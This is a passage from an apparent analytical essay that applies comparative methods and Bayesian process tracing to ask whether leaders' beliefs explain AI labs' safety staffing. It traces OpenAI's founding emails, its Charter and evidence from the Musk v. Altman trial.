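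Meta's older papers are therefore better evidence than its present teams. The institute lists five safety papers from 2024, when sceptics were still in charge, so a company can do some safety research without a worried leader. But the papers don't show that a company can devote a large share of its staff to safety without one, because Meta has published only nine safety papers since 2023 and is much bigger than Anthropic.

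### Mill's methods

In 1843, Mill described two ways of finding a cause by comparing cases. In the method of agreement, a researcher takes cases with the same outcome and looks for the one trait they have in common. In the method of difference, the researcher looks for two cases with different outcomes that are alike in everything except one trait. To use either method, we have to decide which labs have the outcome, a substantial safety team. The evidence is weak, but suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do and that Meta, xAI and Mistral do not.

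The method of agreement rules out independence and public-benefit form as causes, because Google DeepMind has neither. Worried leaders, mission-minded funders and founders from the safety community remain possible causes, because all three labs have them. To isolate the effect of the leader's worry, we would need another lab with a substantial safety team and a worried leader, but with ordinary funders and founders from outside the safety community, and no such lab exists.

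The result also depends on leaving Meta out. If its teams count as substantial, the method finds no common trait, because Meta lacks all five. Lieberson's objection about multiple causes matters here. Meta may have hired safety staff to satisfy regulators, and Anthropic may have hired them because its founders wanted them. Comparing the two companies would then lead a researcher to reject both causes wrongly, since neither operated in both.

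Testing the effect of a leader's professed beliefs by the method of difference requires two labs that match on the other four traits but differ in those beliefs. The table contains no such pair. Google DeepMind and xAI differ in outcome and in exactly one trait, the founders' background, so by this method the founders' background is the cause. But both of those cells have question marks. If the two signatures on the extinction statement are enough to place xAI's founders in the safety community, the labs match on all five traits and still have different outcomes. The explanation would then have to be something outside the table.

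Reclassifying xAI's early funders as ordinary gives us a pair of labs, xAI and Meta, that differ in the table only in the leader's professed belief. The lab with the worried leader seems, if anything, to have the smaller safety team. This would count against belief-driven allocation if the companies were otherwise alike, but Meta is far older and larger, earns its money from advertising and has had to deal with regulators for much longer. Matching labs on five columns does not control for traits left out of the table.

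### Qualitative comparative analysis

The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis in 1987 to study outcomes that depend on several traits together or can come about in more than one way. The researcher lists every possible combination of traits and records which outcome occurred in each. If two combinations have the same outcome and differ in only one trait, the researcher drops that trait, because it made no difference there. The researcher repeats this step until no more traits can be dropped.

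The labs with substantial safety teams in the table have only two combinations of traits. OpenAI and Anthropic have all five traits. Google DeepMind has a worried leader, mission-minded funders and founders from the safety community, but is neither independent nor a public-benefit company. The combinations differ in both of these last two traits, so the researcher can't drop either one directly. Doing so would require two more labs with the same kind of leader, funders and founders, one an independent lab that isn't a public-benefit company and the other a subsidiary that is. No lab fits either description, so the researcher can conclude only that a lab has a substantial safety team if it has the first three traits and either both or neither of the last two, which does little more than describe the three labs.

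Researchers often simplify such a result by assuming outcomes for the combinations of traits that no lab has. If they use whichever assumptions give the simplest result, the analysis no longer includes the leader's belief and treats having founders from the safety community as sufficient by itself for a substantial team. All three labs with substantial teams have such founders, and none of the other three do.

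There are 16 combinations with founders of that kind, and existing labs match only two of them. The short answer therefore assumes that labs in the other 14 would build large safety teams, including one in which the leader dismisses catastrophic risk, the funders want only profit and a conglomerate owns the lab. Nobody has seen a lab like that build a large safety team. Both of the combinations that labs do match have worried leaders, so the conclusion that the leader doesn't matter comes from the assumption.

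Even the perfect match between founders and safety teams is unremarkable, because four of the 20 possible groups of three labs exactly match the presence or absence of some trait in the table. The match would also disappear if either of the uncertain entries about founders, for xAI and Google DeepMind, were reversed. Those two labs would then have the same combination of traits but opposite outcomes, so the researcher would have to add a sixth trait, doubling the number of possible combinations to 64.

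Many of the empty combinations will probably stay empty, because the traits tend to occur together. Donors who fear extinction seldom finance a leader who dismisses the idea, and founders who share that fear are more likely to choose a legal form that lets directors put safety before profit. A lab can move from one combination to another, but the move does not necessarily help the comparison. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI started as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation a month later, gave up that status in May 2024 and passed to SpaceX in February 2026. These changes took the lab through three of the 32 combinations in three years, but Musk was in charge and warning of catastrophe throughout.

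## How process tracing tests an explanation

Researchers cannot create labs with the missing combinations of traits by experiment, but a lab's own records may show how its safety team came about. Process tracing uses such records to test rival explanations of a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, in which the suspects are the hypotheses and the clues are the evidence. At a lab, the clues might be who proposed the first safety positions, who approved them and what reasons they gave at the time.

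The researcher states the rival explanations, works out what each predicts about events inside the case, collects evidence, and compares how well the explanations predicted it. TASO's *Process Tracing*, a guide from a British organisation that studies access to higher education, follows the political scientists Ricks and Liu in dividing this work into seven steps. In the first five, which come before any data collection, the researcher states the hypotheses, sets out a timeline, draws a diagram of the suspected causes, finds the points at which someone could have chosen differently, and works out what would have followed if they had. The last two steps are to look for evidence for the main hypothesis and then for its rivals.

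Looking for alternative choices can keep a researcher from misreading a document. Suppose a chief executive signed ten job offers to safety researchers. If a grant agreement already obliged the lab to hire them, the chief executive had no real choice, and the signatures are no evidence of his or her beliefs. The order of the last two steps is riskier. TASO itself warns that researchers who start with a favourite hypothesis may use the others only to explain whatever is left over.

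Collier adds that a researcher has to describe a case accurately at particular moments before explaining how it changed. Otherwise the researcher could mistake a change in who counts as safety staff, as in Z.ai's two figures, for a change in the team.

### Four kinds of test

Some evidence can support or undermine an explanation more strongly than other evidence. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by whether we would almost certainly find it if the explanation were true, and whether we would be unlikely to find it if the explanation were false. This gives four kinds of test, which we can apply to the explanation that leaders' beliefs determine safety staffing, using an invented lab as an example.

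A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to survive. If the leader's fear of catastrophe produced the safety team, the leader must have been afraid before approving the first safety posts. Letters showing that the leader took no interest in the subject until the team had reached its full size would practically rule the explanation out. Passing proves little, because the leader could have been worried from the start even if the team was created because an investor insisted on it. TASO cites a refinement by Mahoney, who pointed out that some hoops are smaller than others, and so harder to pass. Passing means almost nothing if nearly all AI founders were worried at the time, but it is real evidence if only one in fifty was.

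Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. One such test is whether there is a dated memo in which the leader orders 20 safety posts over investors' objections and gives the risk of human extinction as the reason. Few leaders would write that if investors had demanded the posts. But many worried leaders settle such matters in conversation, so the lack of a memo is only weak evidence against the claim that the leader's beliefs determined staffing.

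Straw-in-the-wind evidence only slightly favours one explanation. For example, a leader might have given a speech about extinction a month before the lab advertised its safety posts. The same worry may have prompted both, or the lab may have timed both to please investors. Collier notes that several weak clues favouring the same explanation can together be important evidence. They are much weaker evidence if they all come from one source, such as the lab's press office.

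A doubly decisive test supports one explanation and eliminates the others. Complete and honest minutes of every meeting that set the safety budget would come close, since they would show who wanted the posts and why. Few labs probably have such minutes, and Collier, citing the political scientist Andrew Bennett, says that single tests this strong are rare in social science. Combining tests can sometimes achieve a similar result. The memo would support the explanation that leaders' beliefs determined the staffing, and proof that the lab had no outside money until the team was complete would eliminate the explanation that funders imposed it.

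The same clue can belong to different categories depending on what the researcher already knows. In Collier's Holmes story, the police find an odd knife with the dead man. The knife is a smoking gun if nobody would carry one like it innocently, and a weak clue if it is only a little unusual. The leader's memo would also be a weak clue if leaders in this industry routinely cited extinction to justify anything they wanted.

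### Updating the odds

The four categories are points on a continuous scale, which researchers can express in numbers. Bayes' rule sets out how far a piece of evidence should change the odds between two explanations:

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the relative plausibility of the two explanations before the researcher sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are their relative plausibility afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

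Suppose that either belief-driven allocation or funder selection explains the invented lab's safety team, and that the researcher starts with even odds. The hoop test asks whether the leader was worried before the first safety hire. The researcher puts the probability of this at 0.95 under belief-driven allocation, leaving a little room for a worry that the leader kept private, and at 0.60 under funder selection. If the leader was worried:

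Posterior odds = 1 × (0.95 / 0.60) = 1.58

Probability of belief-driven allocation = 1.58 / (1 + 1.58) = 61%

The memo has a probability of 0.30 under belief-driven allocation and 0.05 under funder selection. This likelihood ratio of 6 would by itself raise the probability of belief-driven allocation from 50% to 86%. The table shows the result of each kind of test, starting from even odds.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if belief-driven | Probability if funder selection | Belief-driven allocation if found | Belief-driven allocation if not found |
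|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | Speech shortly before the job advertisements | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | Leader worried before the first safety hire | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | Memo overruling investors because of extinction risk | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | Full minutes in which the leader asks for the posts out of fear | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

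The probability falls to 42% only if the researcher has searched the leader's papers and not found the memo. If the lab refuses access, the researcher has learned nothing about the memo and the probability stays at 50%. TASO gives the example of feeling for change in a pocket. Feeling no coins is strong evidence that the pocket has none, because anyone who felt inside would have noticed them.

If the leader was worried early and the memo exists, the researcher can multiply the two ratios, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that under either explanation, learning about one would not change the probability of the other. The odds are then 1.58 × 6 = 9.5, or a probability of 90%.

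The pieces of evidence in this example are probably not independent. A leader who has talked about extinction for years may describe any safety post in those terms, even one that an investor demanded. Suppose that, among leaders who were worried early, 30% would write the memo under belief-driven allocation and 15% under funder selection. The memo's likelihood ratio is then only 2. The odds become 1.58 × 2 = 3.17, and the probability of belief-driven allocation is 76% instead of 90%.

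The 15% also means that the researcher's first estimate of 5% was too low. Under funder selection, 60% of leaders are worried early, and if 15% of those write the memo, at least 9% of all leaders do. People often make inconsistent judgements like this without noticing, and using numbers lets somebody check them.

### Subjective probabilities

Nobody has counted how often worried chief executives write such memos, so the figures above are guesses. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, concede that researchers cannot specify these probabilities unambiguously. They treat a probability as the degree of belief that is rational given limited information, and argue that writing it down helps researchers find where they disagree and learn to reason more consistently. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, recalls the political scientist Macartan Humphreys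 making a similar point, that stating probabilities as numbers makes explicit the judgements researchers had to make anyway.

Suppose a second researcher accepts everything in the independent version of the example except the probability of the memo under funder selection, which she puts at 0.20 instead of 0.05. Her ratio for the memo is 1.5, and she ends at 70% rather than her colleague's 90%. They now know they disagree about how often leaders cite the risk of extinction to justify posts that someone else demanded. They could look for evidence on this in, for example, memos about posts that a regulator is known to have required.

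The result also depends on the starting odds. With the same two pieces of independent evidence, a researcher who began at 20% ends at 70%, and one who began at 80% ends at 97%. If the memo's likelihood ratio is only 2, the researcher who began at 20% ends at 44% and still thinks funder selection is more likely. Reporting only the final percentage hides how much it depends on the starting odds and the ratios, so it is better to give the likelihood ratios and let readers apply them to their own starting odds.

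Fairfield and Charman applied the approach to Fairfield's earlier study of taxes on economic elites in unequal democracies, replacing its process-tracing tests with explicit probabilities. Doing this for every document in a case would be extremely tedious, and for most studies it makes sense only for the few pieces of evidence that affect the result most. A ratio of 6 is a different claim from a ratio of 1.5, and a critic can dispute either, though no such figure should be trusted to the second decimal place.

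### The causal model behind the evidence

According to *Process Tracing with Causal Models*, a clue is informative only if the researcher assumes something about how the causes work. Better guesses would not remove the need for this assumption. The chapter gives an example in which a step between cause and outcome provides no information.

In a lab, the chain might run from a worried leader, through a separate safety department, to a large safety staff. Each step could make the next more or less likely. A worried leader might create a safety department, or might avoid one in order to spread safety work across every team. A separate department might enlarge the safety staff by defending its budget, or shrink it because everyone else leaves safety to the specialists. A worried leader could therefore bring about a large staff in two ways, by creating a department that enlarges it or by avoiding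 one that would have shrunk it.

Suppose the researcher has no idea which of these effects is more common. Each link then has four equally likely possibilities: the earlier step causes the later one, the earlier step prevents it, the later step happens regardless, or the later step never happens. At a lab with a worried leader and a large safety staff, the probability that the worry caused the large staff is 25%. Finding a safety department rules out one of the two ways the worry could have caused the large staff, but it also rules out half of the other possibilities, so the probability stays at 25%. Finding no department rules out the other way and also leaves the probability at 25%.

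The evidence becomes useful once the researcher assumes that worry never prevents a department from being created and that a department never shrinks the staff. If the remaining possibilities are equally likely, the explanation starts with a probability of about 20%. Looking for a department is then a hoop test, because the probability rises only to about 25% if there is one and falls to zero if there isn't. But the assumption may be wrong, since Anthropic says that it deliberately does not confine safety to one function.

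Too much certainty is just as unhelpful. If researchers already know that every worried leader creates a safety department, they learn nothing from finding one at a lab with a worried leader. The chapter concludes that process tracing works best when researchers know enough to interpret a clue but not enough to predict it.

### What each explanation predicts at a lab

The table lists possible findings from founding documents, hiring timelines and funding dates, and how probable each is under four explanations of a large safety team. "Likely" means a probability of at least 70%, "unlikely" means at most 30%, and "open" means the explanation makes no clear prediction. These ratings are judgements about a typical lab whose records a researcher can see. Findings marked "shared" are likely under all four explanations, so they cannot help a researcher choose between the explanations.

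| Record | Possible finding | Belief-driven allocation | Funder selection | Staff selection | Reverse causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding documents | They commit the lab to safe AI (shared) | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Founding documents | The leader wrote about catastrophe in the first draft, before talking to funders or safety researchers | Likely | Open | Open | Unlikely |
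| Founding documents | Safety terms first appear in a draft that a funder requested | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Hiring timeline | The safety team grows as the lab grows (shared) | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Hiring timeline | The lab budgets for safety posts before it has candidates | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Open |
| Hiring timeline | Researchers ask to do safety work and the lab creates posts for them | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Open |
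| Hiring timeline | Safety staff resign in large numbers while their budget stays the same | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Open |
| Hiring timeline | The leader's first warnings come after safety researchers have joined | Unlikely | Open | Open | Likely |
| Funding dates | The safety team grows after a large funding round (shared) | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Funding dates | Safety hiring begins soon after an agreement that requires it | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
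| Funding dates | The lab keeps its safety posts after safety-minded funders leave | Likely | Unlikely | Open | Open |

The findings that rival explanations share are also the easiest to collect. A founder can make a general promise of safe AI without giving anything up, and it would please worried donors and recruits equally. New money pays for more staff of every kind, so a larger safety team after a funding round does not show that the investors asked for one. A researcher would need to know the terms of the investment, or at least whether the safety team grew faster than the rest of the lab.

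No finding in the table is likely under belief-driven allocation and unlikely under all three rivals, so the case for belief-driven allocation has to combine several findings that each count against a different rival. If the leader wrote about catastrophe in the first draft, reverse causation becomes less plausible, but a funder may have chosen the lab because of that draft. If the lab budgeted for posts before it had candidates, that counts against staff selection but not against funder selection.

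Three findings can distinguish belief-driven allocation from funder selection: a funder's draft, an agreement that requires hiring, and the survival of safety posts after the funders leave. If a finding has a probability of at least 0.7 under one explanation and at most 0.3 under the other, its likelihood ratio is at least 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If all three findings favoured belief-driven allocation and were independent, they would raise its probability from 50% to at least 93%. But the draft and the agreement could easily be two versions of one document. Counting them as one finding lowers the minimum to 84%.

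The column for funder selection assumes that funders impose safety terms. Funders may instead choose labs that already have large safety teams. The team would then come before the money, as belief-driven allocation also predicts. The funders' choice would not explain why the lab first hired safety staff, but it might explain why the lab survived while others with similar teams ran out of money. The history of one surviving lab is poor evidence of that effect.

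A common origin is harder still to test. If the leader, the money and the first recruits all came from one founding circle, many of the findings that suggest the leader's beliefs determined safety staffing would appear even if they had not. The researcher would have to look at friendships and donations from before the lab existed, and find out whether the leader or someone else in the circle came up with the idea for the safety posts.

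### Explanations that are true together

The calculations so far assume that exactly one explanation is correct, although several can be correct at once. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett 2021) responds to critics who doubted that Bayesian process tracing can handle such cases. The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive, but a single hypothesis can include several causes. A detective with two suspects can consider three hypotheses: the first acted alone, the second acted alone, or they worked together.

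At the invented lab, the three hypotheses would be that the leader's fear alone produced the safety team, that a funder's demands alone did, and that both contributed. The researcher gives each a starting probability of one third and then finds the memo about extinction. Suppose its probability is 0.30 if the leader's fear was involved, with or without the funder, and 0.05 if only the funder mattered. The new probabilities are:

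Fear alone = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.30) = 46%

Funder alone = 0.05 / 0.65 = 8%

Both = 0.30 / 0.65 = 46%

The probability that the leader's fear contributed has risen from 67% to 92%, while the probability that the funder contributed has fallen only from 67% to 54%. Someone who considered just two hypotheses would have treated the same memo as strong evidence against the funder.

Saying that the leader and the funder both contributed is still ambiguous. Each may have needed the other's support, in which case the lab would have had no large team under an unworried leader. Or either may have been able to secure the team alone, so a different leader would have made no difference. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of a change of leader has to treat these as separate hypotheses and look for evidence of what each side would have done if the other had refused.

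### Finer steps and single links

King, Keohane and Verba objected that the search for steps between a cause and its effect never ends. A researcher could trace the larger team back to a decision to create posts, the decision to a conversation between the leader and the head of research, and the leader's fear in that conversation to what the leader had read that morning. In practice, the researcher can stop when further detail would be about equally probable under every remaining explanation. The leader's reading that morning would rarely help to decide whether the leader or an investor wanted the posts.

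This answers the practical complaint but leaves a logical one. Each step in the chain is itself a causal claim, and we cannot observe what would have happened without the supposed cause. The philosopher Rosa Runhardt illustrated this in 2015 with a study of the Second Chechen War, which found that foreign fighters arrived, training camps followed, and insurgents then adopted more radical tactics. Evidence that the camps existed does not show that the insurgents would have used other tactics without them. Runhardt recommended comparisons with similar conflicts that had no foreign fighters. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, replies that sufficiently similar cases are hard to find. The same difficulty makes a comparison of frontier labs so weak.

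Wang offers a partial solution. Different causes may produce the same general outcome but different details, and a researcher can check those details within a single case. His example is Vesla Weaver's 2007 study of why the United States adopted harsher crime laws between about 1965 and 1972. Weaver argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up the issue of crime to regain control of racial policy. The rival explanations were that Congress was responding to rising crime or to public anger about civil rights protests.

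Some of Weaver's evidence came from the content of the laws. Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 pieces of legislation against rioting between 1965 and 1969, although riots accounted for little of the rise in crime. They also redirected police grants from cities to states, a technical change that angry voters would hardly have known to ask for. Public anger also came too late to explain the first of these laws, which passed before the public began paying much attention to crime in 1966. The politicians behind the new laws had earlier led the opposition to civil rights.

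A researcher could examine a safety team in the same way, looking at what it works on, when it hired and who chose its members. If a leader created the team out of fear of extinction, we would expect much of its work to concern loss of control or biological weapons, and we would expect the leader or close colleagues to have chosen its first members. If an investor wanted protection from lawsuits, the team would probably work on harm to users, and it might grow after investments closed. These expectations depend on background assumptions, such as that the investor does not also fear extinction. An investor who did would want the same research as the leader, so the team's subject matter would not distinguish the two explanations, though the dates and the choice of staff still might.

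Even a perfect match would not show whether the lab would have staffed safety differently under an unworried leader. Wang cites the philosopher Matthew Rellihan's argument that people are purposeful and tend to find another route to a goal when one is blocked. Suppose the leader's fear did lead to the safety team, but the co-founders would have insisted on an equally large one if the leader had shown no interest. Process tracing would correctly attribute the team to the leader's fear. Yet the lab's safety share would have been the same without that fear, so the fear's effect, defined as the difference between the two outcomes, would be zero. To tell whether it was zero, a researcher would need evidence about the co-founders, such as whether they had the votes to overrule a reluctant chief executive.

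### Writing predictions down in advance

A researcher who already knows the outcome can usually find evidence that seems to explain it. In *Process tracing, causal inference, and civil war*, Lyall recommends setting out the hypotheses, and the evidence that would count for or against them, before testing begins. He also advises against reasoning backwards from a known outcome to the process that produced it, especially without a comparison case to check for the same process.

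A written list limits hindsight partly because it records the searches that failed. Suppose a researcher with full access to the archive decides to look for five independent documents, each as informative as the memo with its ratio of 6. She finds one. If she reports only that one, the probability of belief-driven allocation appears to be 86%. Each missing document has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74, and including all four lowers the probability to 64%.

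Some Bayesians think it should not matter whether a researcher forms a hypothesis before or after seeing the evidence for it. A video of a burglary is strong evidence against the burglar even if the police had never suspected him before they watched it, and a surprising document can likewise support a hypothesis that it suggested. This is mathematically correct but hard to apply, because most documents are less clear than a video, and someone who has already read a founder's letter will find it hard to judge how surprising the letter would have been under a rival explanation. A researcher who thinks of a new hypothesis halfway through can still test it on evidence nobody has examined yet, and should also reassess the old evidence under it.

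Advance predictions work less well for famous companies. Anyone who writes down expectations about OpenAI or Anthropic today already knows roughly who founded them and who left, and may unconsciously choose predictions that will come true. It would help to have people who don't follow the industry set the probabilities, or to predict what is in documents that are still sealed, such as court exhibits.

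### From one lab to others

If process tracing established that a leader's fear produced one lab's safety team, it would show that this can happen and how it happened there. It would not give the average effect of leaders' beliefs on staffing, or show that a worried leader elsewhere would do the same. How far the finding extends to other labs depends on the conditions that made it possible. A founder who controls the board may be able to act on fear by hiring safety staff, while an equally frightened executive at a subsidiary may have to ask the parent company for the money.

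Lyall recommends tracing events in a comparison case too, preferably a similar one that lacks the suspected cause or the outcome. If the leader of a lab with a tiny safety team had written a similar memo about extinction, a researcher would learn that such memos do not always lead to hiring. Lyall also suggests tracing how each case came to have the suspected cause. For labs, that means finding out how a worried person came to be in charge, since a donor who chose the chief executive may have influenced the staffing too.

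The choice of interviewees can distort even a careful study. Elisabeth Wood interviewed 200 peasants to study why peasants supported the rebels in El Salvador's civil war. All but 24 had taken part in the insurgency in some way, although about two thirds of the population had not. Lyall, who otherwise admires Wood's work, thinks this could exaggerate the importance of the emotional motives she found. Interviews with a lab's safety researchers have the same weakness, because they leave out people who refused a job there, and those people may know more than anyone about staff selection.

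Lyall also advises testing an explanation on cases other than the one that suggested it. If the same sequence of events appears at both OpenAI and Anthropic, however, the reason may be that some of the same people made the decisions at both labs.

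## Process tracing applied to OpenAI

OpenAI's funders, senior staff and safety teams changed at different times, so a researcher has a better chance of separating their effects there than at a steadier lab. Many of OpenAI's early emails are also public. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charity Musk helped to fund, and both sides published internal messages to support their case. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

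Most of the evidence below comes from two collections. A forum post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, reproduces founders' messages from 2015 to 2022. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the trial exhibits one by one.

### The founding emails

Altman proposed the project to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In June he added that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In October he suggested that he and Musk form a Safety Board to approve the release of anything dangerous, and in November he planned to write a similar rule into the bylaws and mention it in researchers' contracts.

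None of these plans appears in the launch announcement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December. The announcement does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". Its closest reference to the subject is a remark that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly". Founders who talked about danger only for publicity would probably have done so more in public than in private. These founders did the opposite, which is some evidence that their concern was sincere.

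However, Altman was writing to Musk, who he hoped would fund the project. Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the year before, so anyone who wanted his money had a reason to promise safety. If the probability that Altman would write the June email was 0.8 if he was sincere and 0.7 if he only wanted a donor, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. The email would then raise the probability that he was sincere from 50% to 53%.

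Musk's emails are better evidence of his own motives, because he was the one with the money. In November 2015 he reasoned that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "action should follow belief", even if SpaceX and Tesla got less of his time. This is close to a smoking gun for the claim that a leader's fear helped create OpenAI. But Musk was deciding how to spend his own time, and neither collection contains a 2015 email in which anyone proposes a safety team.

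Musk's fear was largely about a competitor, Google. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Musk testified he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had most of the money, computers and talent. When Brockman asked in February 2016 how much to offer researchers, Musk replied that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told him to pay whatever it took. His fear led him to approve higher pay for people who could help OpenAI beat DeepMind, and hiring them would tend to lower the share of staff working on safety.

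A plan from July 2017 has the same emphasis. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, emailed Musk and Brockman a list of what the lab needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). The list consisted of the best research results each year, about eight times as many processors, an overwhelming hardware advantage, and growth from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He did not mention safety research. A safety team already existed and the email was mainly about money, so the omission doesn't show that he thought safety unimportant. Still, if fear of catastrophe determined whom OpenAI hired, we would expect some sign of it in a hiring plan.

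Critics of OpenAI's later restructuring find a different motive in the same emails. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's first message as evidence that the founders wanted to keep profit from driving the development of AGI. On that reading, the founders could also have feared catastrophe. The profit motive they wanted to avoid explains why they chose a non-profit, but it does not predict how many safety researchers the non-profit would employ.

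### The 2018 Charter

Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter on 2 April 2018, six weeks after Musk left the board. The Verge dates the final version to 9 April. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published the next day, is consistent with that date. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead.

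The draft and the final version have identical passages on safety, and the changes elsewhere were minor, such as removing the word "creative" from the definition of AGI. The private and public texts match in this case, but this is a weak test because Altman knew the draft would be public within a week.

An email Brockman wrote in January 2018 gives more evidence about motives. Musk had just threatened to reduce his involvement. Brockman replied that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and that to keep it the lab had to put increasing effort into safety, not the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. He added that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

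Brockman gave reasons based on both reputation and survival in the same paragraph. Someone who feared extinction might well write this, and so might someone trying to keep a worried donor, so the email hardly changes the relative odds of belief-driven allocation and funder selection. It fits best with the hypothesis that both played a role.

The Charter's promises also required little of OpenAI when it made them. They set no budget or number of safety staff, and the promise to help a competitor would typically apply only when that competitor had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the promise to help a competitor. Altman was in charge both when OpenAI published that promise and when it dropped it.

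### Texts written to recruit, raise money and win a lawsuit

The founders told each other that the launch announcement was meant to recruit researchers. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote three days before it appeared. Brockman had said earlier that the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers they wanted to hire. Musk's and Altman's drafts both admitted that the pay was low, but the published version says instead that "the work is difficult." On launch day, Altman asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 because DeepMind was preparing counter-offers.

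The announcement's promise of openness differed from the founders' private expectations. It said that OpenAI would strongly encourage researchers to publish. Three weeks later, Sutskever told the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." The founders did not hide this view completely, since in March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a *Wired* fact checker that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology. But someone who relied on the announcement alone would have misjudged the founders' beliefs about openness, which is closely related to safety.

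The funding figure was also partly for show. Brockman had planned to announce $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending, so he suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't. OpenAI later said that, as a non-profit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024), or roughly 14% of the pledge in total. In court the two sides blamed each other. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer said Musk had promised to help raise the billion and pulled out when he could not have full control.

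Litigants also chose which messages the public would see. In 2024, OpenAI published some of Musk's emails with heavy redactions, including one from December 2018 in which he put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant at 0%. Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins* reproduces the version from the trial, which restores Demis Hassabis's name and includes Altman's reply. In a post about Brockman's private journal, OpenAI accuses Musk of quoting snippets that mean something else in context. Before the trial, the parties also negotiated over which passages of sworn testimony to use, according to Qazinform's *Musk and Altman update evidence as OpenAI court battle intensifies*.

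The subject of the trial narrowed the selection further. The judge told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, and *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that she would not allow claims about human extinction in front of the jury. So neither side had much reason to produce budgets or job approvals for the safety team. The founders also kept some matters out of writing. In December 2018, Altman told Musk he would rather not discuss fundraising by email. If the published record contains no memo ordering the creation of safety jobs, that is almost no evidence that nobody wrote one.

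Dates need checking as well. The Verge reports that OpenAI's articles of incorporation, filed in December 2015, give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That phrase is in the 2018 Charter but not in the 2015 announcement, so it may come from a later, amended version of the articles. Tax returns are easier to date. Fortune (2026) found that the returns for 2016 and 2017 mention helping the world to build "safe AI technology", and Willison has traced how OpenAI edited that mission statement in 2018, 2020 and 2021. But these mission statements are still public texts, and a few changed words do not show that anyone joined or left a safety team.

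Decisions in which leaders risk or give up something are better evidence of their beliefs than any of these texts. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. One proposed division of shares gave Musk 51% and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. The two then told Musk that the plan could give him absolute control over AGI, and that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

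They had risked losing a valuable stake and their largest donor, so the fear was probably real. They were also thinking about money. Brockman wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to a billion dollars?", though he told the court this was a secondary consideration, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*. The fear led them to refuse a deal but not, as far as the emails show, to hire anyone.

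### Funding and staffing in sequence

The dates in the table come from trial exhibits and from announcements by OpenAI and its funders, except the dates when the two later teams ended, which come from statements and press reports at the time.

| Date | Funding and control | Safety staff and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Donors pledge $1 billion | The launch announcement mentions no safety team |
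| 2016 | Musk gives $15.4 million | OpenAI builds its first safety team |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants $30 million over three years | The safety team already exists |
| August 2017 to February 2018 | Musk holds back a quarterly $5 million, then leaves the board | Safety staff object to a fundraising plan |
| April 2018 | No change | OpenAI publishes the Charter |
| March 2019 | OpenAI creates a capped-profit company, with Altman as chief executive | Safety is one of three main areas of work |
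| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | No count published |
| December 2020 to 2021 | Open Philanthropy's grant has run its course | Dario Amodei and colleagues leave and found Anthropic |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further investment of several billion dollars | No count published |
| July 2023 | No change | OpenAI creates the Superalignment team and promises it 20% of existing computing power |
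| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman, who returns within days | No immediate change |
| May 2024 | No change | The Superalignment team's two leaders resign and OpenAI dissolves it |
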